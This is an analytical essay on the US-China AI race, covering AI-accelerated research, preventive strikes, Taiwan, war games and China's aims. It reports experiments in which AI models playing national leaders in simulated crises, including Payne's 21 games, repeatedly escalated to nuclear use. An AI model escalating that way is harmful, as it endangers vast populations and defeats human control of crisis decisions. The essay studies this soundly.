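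In the Harvard Gazette interview *Who’ll win AI race?* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman says the race has no finish line. He compares AI companies to carmakers who raise their top speed from 300 miles an hour to 400 and then 500. Racing drivers care about the difference, but everyone else can manage with a much slower car. He also thinks AI companies are easier to challenge than social networks, because people joined Facebook to be with their friends but can switch from ChatGPT to Claude whatever their friends use. He expects each country to copy what the other discovers, because he thinks it is almost impossible to stop knowledge about AI from spreading.

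Furman makes an exception for national security. In cybersecurity and espionage, he says, the second-best model "just may not work", because a system's usefulness depends on how it compares with the rival's. A hospital can use last year's model to summarise patients' notes, but that model may not protect its network against hackers using this year's model.

This exception also limits Leonard's prediction, quoted by Alnajar, that AI will become a commodity, because the newest models can stay rare even after older ones become cheap and common. Leonard is probably right about most commercial uses, where buyers will accept a model that is good enough. He would be right about military uses only if rivals also obtained the best models quickly.

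Raghuram Rajan, a former governor of India's central bank, expects other laboratories to catch up with the first one to have a fully self-improving model. In Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, he suggests that the first might gain a month or two before others followed, and that some of them might find techniques that put them in front. Laboratories already overtake one another regularly and hire one another's staff. Rajan thinks a permanent winner is implausible unless it disables or destroys its competitors.

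Staff move less easily between San Francisco and Beijing than within San Francisco, so his evidence applies better to companies in one country than to the two superpowers. Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman leave open whether catching up is easy in a *Foreign Affairs* article, which appears online as Kritik Bakış's *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. If it is easy, they think the contest is mostly about spreading American systems abroad before China spreads its own. If it is hard, they put more emphasis on protecting the inputs and know-how that let a country's advances build on each other.

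### When AI helps to build AI

The best argument that a lead would grow is that the leader could use its AI to do AI research. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought estimates that only a few dozen top researchers drive the biggest innovations today. According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he imagines a company running thousands or millions of AI researchers of the same quality, with each generation helping to design a better one. Estimates based on interviews with AI researchers suggest this could make progress two to 20 times faster. Davidson thinks a thousandfold leap in capability within a year is possible.

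Faster progress doesn't lengthen a lead if the follower speeds up in the same way a little later, but unequal computing power could. AI systems that do research need chips to run. On Kahl's figures, if both countries used the same share of their chips for research, American companies could run about seven of these systems for every Chinese one. China would then fall further behind each month, unless it could copy American results easily or use its chips much more efficiently.

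The evidence that AI is speeding up AI research has become much stronger. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports that METR found the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. METR attributes perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, though it calls that figure uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. It found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle that would slow progress over the next year.

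At the new pace, a six-month lead covers almost as much progress as a year's lead did before. That speedup is significant, but it is much smaller than the century of military progress in a decade that Aschenbrenner expects, and it is in AI models, not weapons. METR studied one company and found that AI can't yet contribute very significantly to the essential stages of training without human help.

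Anthropic's own figures look more dramatic. The company said in June 2026 that its engineers were adding about eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and that its AI model Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the new code. In a survey of 130 employees, the typical respondent said they produced about four times as much with AI as without it. Business Standard's *Recursive self-improvement explained* notes Anthropic's warning that such numbers probably overstate the gain, since more code isn't necessarily better code. The gap between eight times the code and about twice the rate of improvement suggests that programming is only one of the limits on research. Researchers also have to choose good ideas and wait for chips to run experiments.

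An intelligence explosion requires each improvement in AI to produce another at least as large. Ramez Naam, a technology writer, calculates that the feedback would have to be about five to ten times stronger than it is now even to sustain itself (Naam, in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*). For example, a 10 per cent improvement in AI might lead to a further improvement of 1 or 2 per cent, then a much smaller one, until the effect died out. AI would then speed up progress without setting off an explosion. Naam admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

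A shortage of data makes it hard to tell how close AI is to that threshold. In October 2026, *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues) reported that no publicly disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. It also found that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much computing power it uses or how many of its ideas improve a model. Without those figures, a government can't tell whether a rival's research is twice as fast as before or about to become twenty times as fast.

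Present evidence suggests that a lead is becoming more valuable, but there is little sign that a short one would become permanent. That would most plausibly change if AI took over the research that people still do, in a country with many more chips than its rival. The United States is now much better placed to do that than China.

### What a smaller lead could still do

An American defeat in AI could be serious even if China couldn't disarm the United States. Dario Amodei has warned that companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party could put China "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes him and objects that a country with a better model still needs minerals, factories and trained soldiers before it can field drones. That is a fair objection to treating model rankings as military power. But it applies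 less to a Chinese lead than to an American one, because China is already very good at manufacturing.

Cyber operations need far fewer factories. An AI that found software flaws faster than the other side could repair them might steal military plans, shut down ports or interrupt power supplies. Weisiger thinks AGI is more likely to outperform people in cyber operations than anywhere else in war, but he doesn't expect it to leave an enemy helpless, because important systems can stay off outside networks. Russia has had strong reasons to use its best cyber weapons against Ukraine since 2022, but Ukrainian society has kept working.

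Nuclear weapons offer little protection against such attacks. China would have to worry about retaliation if it tried to destroy American cities, but an American president couldn't credibly threaten nuclear war over a week-long blackout in Ohio. A country with a lead in hacking could therefore do a lot of harm before its rival would risk nuclear war. The rival could still hack back, impose sanctions or attack with conventional weapons.

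Fearon thinks that in a conventional war, the ability to disable the enemy's communications while protecting one's own could be very powerful, at least for a short time. If both sides could break into each other's systems, war might become slightly less likely, since neither commander could trust a complicated plan to work. AI could also make missiles and drones faster and more accurate. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory it had disputed with Armenia for decades. A country that was first to use AI well might win similar wars.

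Fearon expects better targeting to help defenders more than attackers, because attackers have to move across open ground. Chinese troops bound for Taiwan would have to cross a strait at least 130 kilometres wide, exposed to any missiles and drones that had survived the opening attack. He worries, though, that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of a war. Their bases are already vulnerable to Chinese missiles. The United States could spread its forces out and make its launchers mobile, but that takes time, so even a temporary Chinese lead could matter if war came before it had finished.

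Fearon compares a serious crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, but only if it cares enough about the outcome. Taiwan has no nuclear weapons, so if China used a lead in AI to win the early fighting around it, an American president would have to decide whether to risk American cities for an island that may matter more to China than to the United States.

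## Would a close race lead to war?

James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could safely disarm a nuclear power. If he is right, neither Washington nor Beijing has to destroy the other's AI to survive. But a government that expects the winner of the race to win everything might attack even if he is right.

A race could lead to war in several ways. One government might attack the other's AI programme before it could pull ahead. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, might become a fight over AI as well as the island. Armed forces might automate their decisions so much that nobody had time to catch a mistake. In any crisis, each side might misjudge the other's strength or intentions.

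### When a preventive attack makes sense

Political scientists often trace preventive wars to promises that can't be enforced. A country about to become much stronger can promise not to abuse its strength, but nobody can make it keep that promise afterwards, so its rival may prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning. Fearon made this argument in a 1995 article, long before he wrote about AI.

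Suppose Chinese leaders think that living under an American superintelligence would be just as bad as a nuclear war. They see a 20 per cent chance that an American project will produce one, a 30 per cent chance that bombing the project would stop it, and a 10 per cent chance that the bombing would start a nuclear war. An attack would remove 6 percentage points of risk (30 per cent of 20 per cent) and add 10, so they should hold back. Now suppose they become 80 per cent sure that the project will succeed, and think an attack has a 50 per cent chance of stopping it. The attack would then remove 40 points of risk and still add 10, so the same reasoning would favour attacking.

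In this example, China's leaders change their minds about attacking without any change in the military balance. They only have to become more confident that the project will work and that they can stop it. If they thought bombing would merely delay the project by a year, they would have much less reason to attack.

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash identify the variables that create pressure for preventive war and apply them to AGI in three scenarios. They conclude that the probability of war is low, but that a country is more likely to go to war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

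The second finding is surprising because Katzke and Futerman worry mostly about an attack by the country that is behind, but there are good reasons to worry about the leader too. A country that already has AGI knows what its AGI can do, while a country that fears a rival's unfinished project has to guess what that project will produce. The leader might also be able to use its AGI to make an attack easier. And a lead is likely to last only if the leader stops others from catching up, so a government that wants a permanent advantage has a reason to use force.

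That government could be the American one. In CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes argues that in some circumstances the United States should consider military strikes on the data centres that train and run a Chinese AGI, and perhaps strike before China has built one. He adds that officials would have to consider the risk of a general war.

Uncertainty about AGI could make leaders more or less willing to launch a preventive attack. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary of its research on such attacks, notes that uncertainty might make the pressure to act especially strong. But it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing they can't judge.

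"Low" is a judgement about hypothetical situations, since nobody has had a monopoly on AGI, but the record of preventive attacks supports it. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007, and Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in 2025. None of the countries attacked had nuclear weapons. Data centres are vulnerable too. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. But attacking a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia would be much more dangerous than attacking one in Bahrain, because the United States and China have nuclear weapons.

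Great powers did take such risks before nuclear weapons existed. Japan attacked the United States in December 1941, a few months after Washington had cut off its oil. Japanese leaders knew that the United States had far more industry, but expected their position to get worse as their fuel ran out. American controls on chips are much less severe, since China can make its own chips, but Japan's decision shows that a country may attack a stronger one if it expects to grow weaker.

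### China's bomb, 1963 and 1964

The United States once considered a preventive attack on China. In August 1963, John F. Kennedy told reporters that a nuclear-armed China could create a more dangerous situation than any since the Second World War. American officials expected China to test a nuclear weapon within a few years. In 2000, William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the debate from declassified records and found that officials had considered sabotage, commando raids by Chinese Nationalists from Taiwan, and bombing.

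Kennedy first tried to get Soviet help. When Averell Harriman went to Moscow in July 1963 to negotiate a treaty limiting nuclear tests, Kennedy told him to find out whether Nikita Khrushchev would act against China's programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested, although he and Mao Zedong had fallen out by then.

In April 1964 Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against attacking China's nuclear sites. He thought a small Chinese arsenal wouldn't change the balance of power in Asia enough to justify great political damage or military risk, because China would know that using its bombs against the United States or its allies would be suicidal. He also thought an attack would probably delay China's program by only a few years, and that the United States couldn't be sure of finding every important site.

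President Lyndon Johnson met his senior advisers on 15 September. They decided against an unprovoked attack by the United States alone, but agreed to consider one if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask the Soviet Union again about acting together. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, raised this with the Soviet ambassador ten days later, without success. On 16 October China tested its first bomb.

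American intelligence had been wrong about the programme. In a late August estimate, analysts had judged a test unlikely before the end of the year. They had also expected China to use plutonium, but the bomb used enriched uranium. If Johnson had ordered a strike on the plants that seemed most important, he could have started a war without preventing the test.

Politics also discouraged a strike, because the presidential election was weeks away and Johnson was campaigning as the candidate less likely to start a war. But the planner's argument mattered more in the long run, because it addressed the fear that had led Kennedy to consider an attack. China got the bomb, the United States adapted, and Richard Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years later.

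An attack on China's AI would be far riskier than an attack on its nuclear programme would have been in 1964, because China can now retaliate with nuclear weapons. American intelligence would be at least as unreliable as it was then, since spies would have to judge the quality of software as well as find buildings. In 1964, a planner could reassure President Johnson that a few Chinese bombs wouldn't overcome an American arsenal of many thousands. Nobody could give the same assurance about AI to a president who believed that the first superintelligence would make every other weapon useless.

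### Leaders' beliefs and how to discourage an attack

Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that stability depends on what leaders believe AGI can do, even if they are wrong. A government might attack a rival that it thinks will soon be able to disarm a nuclear power with a surprise strike, even though that may be impossible.

Chinese scepticism may be helping to keep the peace for now. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Washington think tank IAPS, suggests that doubt that today's kind of language model can become a superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Someone who doubts that the American laboratories' approach will work has no reason to bomb them. But IAPS also expects China to follow American progress closely, so a convincing breakthrough could change many minds at once.

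This creates a problem for people who advise governments. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 430* (2025) that RAND's research implies a race will make war more likely "if people believe in powerful AI". Experts want politicians to understand what may be coming, but a politician who fully accepts the warning has a stronger motive for a preventive attack. Politicians kept ignorant would meet the first real emergency unprepared, so it would be more useful to tell them about Fearon's doubts as well as Aschenbrenner's expectations.

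Mueller describes three ways to avert an attack, all familiar from nuclear strategy. Denial means making an attack unlikely to succeed, for example by using the hidden and well-defended data centres that Mazarr also wants. Punishment means threatening to retaliate. Reassurance means making peace more attractive, perhaps by being open about a project or sharing some of the technology. In the earlier calculation, denial would reduce the 30 per cent chance that bombing works, punishment would make bombing worse for the attacker, and reassurance would make an American superintelligence less frightening.

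One advantage of denial is that nobody has to identify the attacker. If a training run fails, engineers may not know for weeks whether they made a mistake or a foreign government corrupted the data. If a transformer burns down, the cause might be a spy, a criminal or a badly fitted cable. A threat to punish China means little if the United States can't tell whether China was responsible, and retaliating against the wrong country could start the war the threat was supposed to prevent. Missiles are easier to trace, which is one reason secret sabotage is more likely than bombing.

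### Taiwan and its chip factories

China claimed Taiwan decades before anyone made an advanced chip there, and it would still claim the island if the chip factories disappeared. The chips could make a crisis worse, but they also give everyone a reason to avoid one. The chipmaking machines are so delicate and depend so much on foreign parts and engineers that China could hardly expect to capture them in working order. A war would therefore cut off both China and the United States from Taiwan's chips.

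Losing access to Taiwanese chips would hurt China less than the United States. American export controls already keep the best of these chips away from Chinese companies, so China has less to lose than it used to. If Chinese leaders came to think that AI would decide everything, they could slow American AI by blockading Taiwan, without attacking the United States directly. Tightening the controls strengthens this motive.

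A blockade would be a slow way to win the race, however. It would stop new chips from arriving, but American companies would keep the ones they had, which by Colin Kahl's figures amount to about seven times China's computing power. Chip factories in the United States would also keep running as long as they could get materials and parts. A blockade would help China more if the race was likely to last for years than if the United States was months from a decisive system.

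The United States also has more reason to defend Taiwan while it depends on the island's chips. This dependence, which some Taiwanese call a "silicon shield", may deter China, but it could make an American president more willing to escalate a crisis that might otherwise end in compromise.

In July 2026, members of Congress simulated a crisis of this kind (Defense One, 2026). In the scenario, China surrounded Taiwan without calling it a blockade, while suspected Chinese hackers attacked American ports, freight railways and airports. Some attacks caused immediate disruption, and others seemed designed to preserve access for later. The players had to decide which networks to protect first, and whether moving American forces would deter China or provoke it.

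The exercise shows how hacking could make a Taiwan crisis harder to manage, but it doesn't show that an AI race would make China start one. China's decision would depend mostly on what it thought about Taiwanese politics, its own armed forces and the American response, though AI might affect the timing.

### Fear, anger and overconfidence

War games give less support than expected to the idea that a frightened government would attack first. Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford, reviews the evidence in the book edited by Hal Brands. In a passage that Alnajar quotes, she finds that fear is "far less likely to lead to preemption than anger or overconfidence".

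Some of this evidence comes from her own work. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer report on a war game in which 580 players acted as the cabinets of countries in a crisis. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command network might have a weakness hackers could exploit. Some had a secret way into the enemy's network. The researchers compared teams with different information to see how each kind affected their plans.

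Teams with a secret way into the enemy's network posed a greater danger than teams that feared for their own networks. They trusted their hack to work, so they were more inclined to plan aggressive attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces. The fearful teams didn't rush to use nuclear weapons, but fear encouraged them to automate their nuclear forces or let more people order a launch, which could make an accident more likely.

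Players know that nobody will die, and a weakness in a command network differs from a rival's superintelligence. Even so, this is some of the best evidence available, because it compares many players in different conditions. It is also consistent with Burdette and Demelash's view that the country with the advantage may be more dangerous than the one without it. A government with the world's best hacking AI might attack because it was too sure of winning.

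A smaller set of games seems to contradict Schneider. Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes six sessions RAND ran in 2025 in which analysts, outside experts and some former senior officials advised a fictional American president. In the scenario, American intelligence agencies had discovered that a Chinese AI system was repairing weaknesses in China's networks so quickly that American spies were losing access to them. Cyberattacks then hit American banks, factories and telecoms, and disrupted Taiwan just before a typhoon.

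Many players wanted to sabotage the Chinese system or use their remaining access before it vanished, and several described their position as "use-it-or-lose-it". Others suggested stealing the model. They feared a lasting shift in power, which made them more aggressive, though they didn't know what the Chinese system could do or even whether China had ordered the attacks.

The two results can both be right, because the players were considering different kinds of attack. Fear may make leaders willing to hack a rival's computers while nuclear weapons still seem far too dangerous to use. A race could therefore produce a lot of sabotage without a war, but the other side might mistake the sabotage for preparation for something worse. RAND's players had no comparison group, though, so nobody can tell how much of their aggression came from the AI and how much from being in a crisis.

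In a board game about the AI race, teams play governments and technology companies. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the game's developers have found that governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying "radically transformative AI". They have also found that disrupting the supply of chips slows progress without stopping it, and makes the situation less stable. The attacks are worrying, but players may be quicker to use force in an afternoon's game than a government would be after months of debate.

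RAND designed its newest game, Breakwater, to study preventive attack directly. According to RAND's *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), the researchers want to learn when competitors use cyberattacks or military force to slow each other down, how their beliefs about AI's progress affect the risks they take, and what makes the competition more or less stable. RAND appropriately presents what it has learned from early plays as only "initial observations and hypotheses". A game can reveal motives that its designers hadn't thought of. But it can't show how often a real government would attack, because the designers choose how frightening the situation is, and that choice affects how many players attack.

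Games are more convincing as evidence that rivals can misunderstand each other. In *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (2026), Michael Swaine recalls a private simulation with American and Chinese participants. The Americans thought they were signalling restraint, but the Chinese saw preparations for combat. This misunderstanding arose without an AI race. A race would give both sides more to misread, since a new data centre or a sudden silence from a laboratory could mean many things.

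### Faster and more automated decisions

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of "flash wars", in which automated weapons respond to each other faster than people can intervene. Something similar happened in the stock market in May 2010, when American share prices fell by about 9 per cent and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, partly because trading programs reacted to one another. Exchanges can halt trading and cancel mistaken trades, but armies can't undo a missile strike.

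A country losing a race may have the strongest reason to automate. Rendall and colleagues cite the Soviet "dead hand", a system meant to ensure retaliation even if an American attack killed the country's leaders. A government that feared AI-guided missiles might want a similar system, so that an enemy would gain nothing by killing its leaders. That could deter a deliberate attack, but it would also increase the risk from false alarms. Schneider's vulnerable teams made much the same choice.

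*I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (2026), by Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie, discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three advanced AI models play opposing leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent included threats of strategic nuclear attack.

Those percentages come from only 21 games, so 95 per cent is 20 games and 76 per cent is 16. Other games have had different results. In the National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (2024), the human players escalated and showed they were willing to confront China directly, while the AI played defensively and tried to limit the conflict.

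The instructions, the scenario and the choice of model may all affect the result. Dustin League and William Dawson ran their own game, in which AI models played two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they say they don't know what causes escalation. This is a good reason not to put a model in charge of a crisis. It is weaker evidence that a race will cause a war, because no government has said it would let a chatbot decide when to use nuclear weapons. The more likely danger is that an exhausted commander with ten minutes to decide will accept whatever the software recommends.

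### Would a faster and more open race be safer?

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, says she thinks uncertainty is more dangerous than speed. She points to the years between 1945 and 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union knew little about each other's capabilities and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AGI arrived quickly and in the open, the uncertain period before it would be shorter.

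She also hopes governments could use AGI to forecast each other's reactions in a crisis. They could build their own systems and agree on how to test them, so that each had some idea of what the other's forecasts would look like.

Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger, and he believes companies in a hurry are already cutting corners. Speed also leaves less time to discuss what a new system can do, agree on rules for it or set up a way to talk in an emergency. A slower race would prolong the uncertainty, but governments could use the extra time to reduce it.

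Kreps and Brundage disagree partly because they have different timelines for AI. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so moving faster might still leave a decade to prepare. Brundage expected AI to do almost all economically valuable computer work by the end of 2027. If he is even roughly right about the pace, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and going faster would mostly remove what little time is left to prepare.

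Kreps's argument requires outsiders to be able to follow companies' progress, though the companies could keep their code private. She suggests tracking chips, auditing hardware and measuring how much electricity data centres use. Electricity use is hard to hide, but it shows only the size of an effort, and one laboratory could be far ahead of another that uses the same amount of power.

Kreps concedes that racers have good reasons to hide the rest, and she thinks China might prefer secrecy. Each secret becomes more valuable as AGI seems closer, so governments are likely to be least open when openness would help most.

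RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model. In the model, each of two countries first decides how closely to supervise its own AI industry. Then, in each period until AGI arrives, it chooses whether to show restraint, race openly or cheat in secret. A country that can't see what its own companies are doing can't prove to its rival that it is holding back. Threats to punish cheating also become weaker as AGI gets closer, because there is less time left to carry them out.

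The United States had done little to supervise its AI companies when Niall Ferguson wrote *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). He describes a June 2026 order in which Trump asked some companies to submit powerful new models for voluntary government review 30 days before release. Such a review reveals something about a finished model, but little about one that a company is still training or keeps for its own use.

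Even perfect openness might not calm a country that is losing. In 1961 American spy satellites showed that the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than Americans had feared, and in October the Kennedy administration publicly described America's superiority. The truth reassured Americans, but Khrushchev now knew they were aware of his weakness, and a year later he put missiles in Cuba. Historians disagree about his reasons, but many think he wanted a quick way to improve the nuclear balance.

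Kreps's argument therefore works best if openness shows that the two countries are close, or that neither can get a decisive advantage. If openness shows that one is about to win, it removes the uncertainty that might have made the other hesitate. Her case for openness is stronger than her case for speed, and governments could be open without hurrying.

### How much a race adds to the danger

There is good reason to think that a close race makes war more likely, but there is very little evidence of how much. No two nuclear-armed great powers have fought a full-scale war in the 77 years since the first Soviet nuclear test. A common statistical rule for events that haven't happened yet adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, then divides the first by the second. The result is one in 79, or about 1.3 per cent a year and about 6 per cent over five years.

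This is only a crude starting point, because luck helped in 1962 and the United States and China have a dispute over Taiwan that could lead to war even without AI. But it lets us put numbers on different claims about racing. If a close race raised the yearly risk by a tenth, it would add less than one percentage point over five years. If it raised the risk by half, it would add about 3 points, and if it doubled the risk, about 6.

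No study can establish which of these estimates is right. An increase of a few percentage points seems a reasonable guess, because governments have usually held back from attacking nuclear powers, even when frightened. The increase would be much larger only if leaders believed that AI was about to give someone unbeatable power and that an attack could stop it. There is little sign that Chinese leaders believe this now. If they changed their minds, the danger could rise very quickly, and a five-year average would understate the risk during the few months in which they had to decide.

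Serious sabotage is much more likely than war. Governments already hack each other's companies, and the players in RAND's cyber games quickly suggested doing more of it. Most such attacks would probably end with an angry statement and some broken equipment, as most cyberattacks have so far. But a race would probably bring many more attacks, and each one would give a nervous government another chance to misread its rival.

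## What would China do with a lead, and what would the United States do?

A race to superintelligence might raise the risk of a great-power war by a few percentage points. Whether that added risk is worth accepting depends on how much worse a Chinese lead would be than an American one. Neither future is as certain as people who fear losing tend to suggest when they describe Chinese domination in detail and assume that American domination would be harmless.

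### How far China's ambitions reach

Rush Doshi's *The Long Game* (2021) makes the fullest case that China has broad ambitions. Doshi, who worked on China policy in the Biden White House, built a database of Communist Party documents, including memoirs and daily records of senior officials. The Party uses set phrases to tell officials what it has decided, and Doshi tracks how those phrases changed.

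He finds that China has had three strategies since the Cold War. The Tiananmen protests, the Gulf War and the Soviet collapse made Chinese leaders more afraid of the United States, so from 1989 they quietly tried to weaken its power over them. After the 2008 financial crisis they thought America was weaker and began building their own dominance in Asia. Then Brexit, Trump's election and the pandemic convinced them that the West was in decline, and they extended both efforts to the rest of the world.

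According to Doshi, China's leaders became more ambitious each time they thought America had weakened. A clear Chinese lead in AI could have the same effect. He thinks a Chinese-led order might eventually mean American troops leaving Japan and Korea, Beijing ruling Taiwan, and Chinese military bases around the world. China would also dominate industries such as AI and quantum computing. But the strategies he describes stop short of war, and he expects the United States to become poorer and less influential, not occupied.

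In *What Does China Want?*, Kang, Wong and Chan (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion, that China is a status quo power that cares mostly about its borders, sovereignty, foreign trade and the survival of its regime. They used software to analyse 12,000 articles and hundreds of Xi Jinping's speeches, drawing on the Party newspaper *People's Daily* and its policy magazine *Qiushi*. They focused on the phrases "struggle", "rise of the East, decline of the West", and "no intention to replace the United States".

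They also argue that China's aims haven't grown with its power. Its economy grew from $1.2 trillion in 2000 to $17 trillion in 2023, yet almost every major issue it cares about dates to the Qing dynasty, which fell in 1912. Some of its rhetoric is also milder in context. When Xi says the East is rising and the West declining, he often adds that "China has no intention to change the United States, nor to replace it", according to Pearls and Irritations' *China’s ambitions are narrower than Washington thinks* (2026).

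The obvious objection is that a government with secret ambitions would say the same things. In *Correspondence*, a letter to the journal that published the article, Jamie Gruffydd-Jones (2026) writes that the data show "what China says it wants". Kang and colleagues reply that these statements at least reflect the beliefs the Party wants its own people to hold. Pekingnology's *What Does China Want?* goes further and argues that a message becomes damaging to contradict once the Party teaches it in schools and repeats it on the evening news.

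That constraint is probably weak. Chinese state media defended the country's zero-Covid policy for almost three years, but the government dropped it within weeks in December 2022. A reader of Pekingnology adds that rising powers rarely announce that they want to dominate anyone. Imperial Japan, for instance, spoke of a "co-prosperity sphere" that would free Asia from the West.

Word counts can also miss hostile language. In Doshi, Ghiselli and colleagues (2026), a set of letters about the article, Andrea Ghiselli and Todd Hall point out that Beijing usually attacks the United States through euphemisms, which a search for the country's name won't find. Another passage argues that China takes more risks as it gets stronger, even if its goals are old, and that the article overlooks China's clashes with its neighbours. In June 2020, for example, Chinese and Indian soldiers fought with clubs and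 stones on a disputed border, and at least 24 died.

Doshi's evidence has weaknesses too. Memoirs and official diaries reveal more than a newspaper editorial, but he admits that no single document contains the whole strategy. He has to assemble it from many texts, and someone who expects to find a plan may mistake ordinary opportunism for one. For the worldwide stage, which matters most here, he relies partly on Xi's speeches, so he shares some of Kang and colleagues' difficulty in telling what Xi means from what he says.

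Other evidence is also ambiguous. The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2025* accuses China of putting Party principles into the documents of international institutions and its own officials into their leadership. That is an attempt to change the rules, though a fairly ordinary one for a large country. Da Wei of Tsinghua University, quoted by the Sinica Podcast, doubts that China has the ability or much desire to fill the gap Trump has left in world leadership.

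The two accounts agree about Taiwan. Kang and colleagues list it among the places the region has accepted as Chinese, and Doshi includes it in his description of a Chinese-led Asia. Taiwan's 23 million people have never lived under Communist rule, and polls show few want to. A China with better missiles, drones and hackers could therefore start a terrible war even if it wanted only what it already claims.

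Colin Kahl takes a position between the two. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025), he says Washington sees China as wanting, at least, borders beyond those that other countries recognise. Its claims conflict with American treaty commitments in Asia. He also mentions malware that China has hidden in American infrastructure, probably so that it could cut the power in a war. Kahl's position seems the safest reading of the evidence. China is revisionist in its own region and wants more influence elsewhere, but there is little sign that it wants to rule the United States.

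### Is China trying to build AGI first?

China's official plans mostly concern the use of AI. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published an "AI Plus" plan that covers factories, public services, consumer goods and scientific research. It calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent penetration by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. China could meet those targets without building anything close to a superintelligence. A June 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations describes how China turned its online platforms into an "AI deployment machine".

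But China's leaders haven't ignored AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making group, called for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence", a phrase that can mean either AGI or AI with many uses. The next month Beijing's city government published measures to promote it.

Some Chinese companies are more explicit. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, has said his company's goal is AGI. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a starting point and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Earlier that year Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud computing and AI over three years.

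These statements show that some talented people in China want to build superintelligence, but not that the government has decided to build it first. Sam Altman's ambitions wouldn't prove that Washington had a Manhattan Project either. Executives also say such things to attract investors and staff. As late as October 2026, Rendall and colleagues wrote that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence".

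A secret project is possible, since a government that wanted to surprise its rival wouldn't announce one. But advanced chips are scarce in China, so a very large project would probably have to take many of them from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance, and their customers might notice. A sudden diversion of chips from these companies would be better evidence of a race than executives' speeches.

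### Who started talking about a race

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that American actors largely created the idea that both countries are racing to AGI. He and several colleagues wrote a paper tracing how technology companies promoted the idea in newspaper advertisements, such as Alexandr Wang's, and in white papers and congressional hearings. One of those colleagues also wrote the Transformer article that draws on the paper.

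The companies had good commercial reasons to do this. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms race "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them support from their own government and perhaps from others. Andreessen's warning about Chinese domination, for example, was also an argument against regulating his industry.

Paul Triolo gives a different history in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, blaming safety researchers as well as executives. Around 2018, people worried about dangerous AI noticed that control over chips could determine who built the most powerful systems. At first they wanted to keep those systems from anyone who might misuse them. By his account, the concern narrowed to China in 2021 and 2022, and officials in Washington combined it with a strategy of cutting rivals off from essential technologies. The first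 sweeping controls on chip exports followed in October 2022.

Dario Amodei's views changed in a similar way. In 2017 he warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2025, Triolo writes, Amodei staunchly supported winning that race, although the dangers he had named had become more pressing.

Triolo thinks the race is becoming a self-fulfilling prophecy. Chinese officials now know that some Americans expect AGI to give its owner a decisive advantage, though he doubts they have thought through what this implies. He also says the companies building China's best models are civilian, with little or no connection to the armed forces. But a civilian company's model can still be useful to an army.

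Ó hÉigeartaigh and Triolo give us reasons to distrust confident claims from Silicon Valley. But even if lobbyists exaggerated the race, China might still be racing, so we need to look at what it is doing.

Supporters of racing can also say that China's present intentions matter less than its capabilities. Xi could change his mind about superintelligence quickly, while building data centres and training engineers takes years. A country that uses AI throughout its economy also trains people and builds power stations that it could later use for a race. An American government that waited for proof of China's intentions might find out too late.

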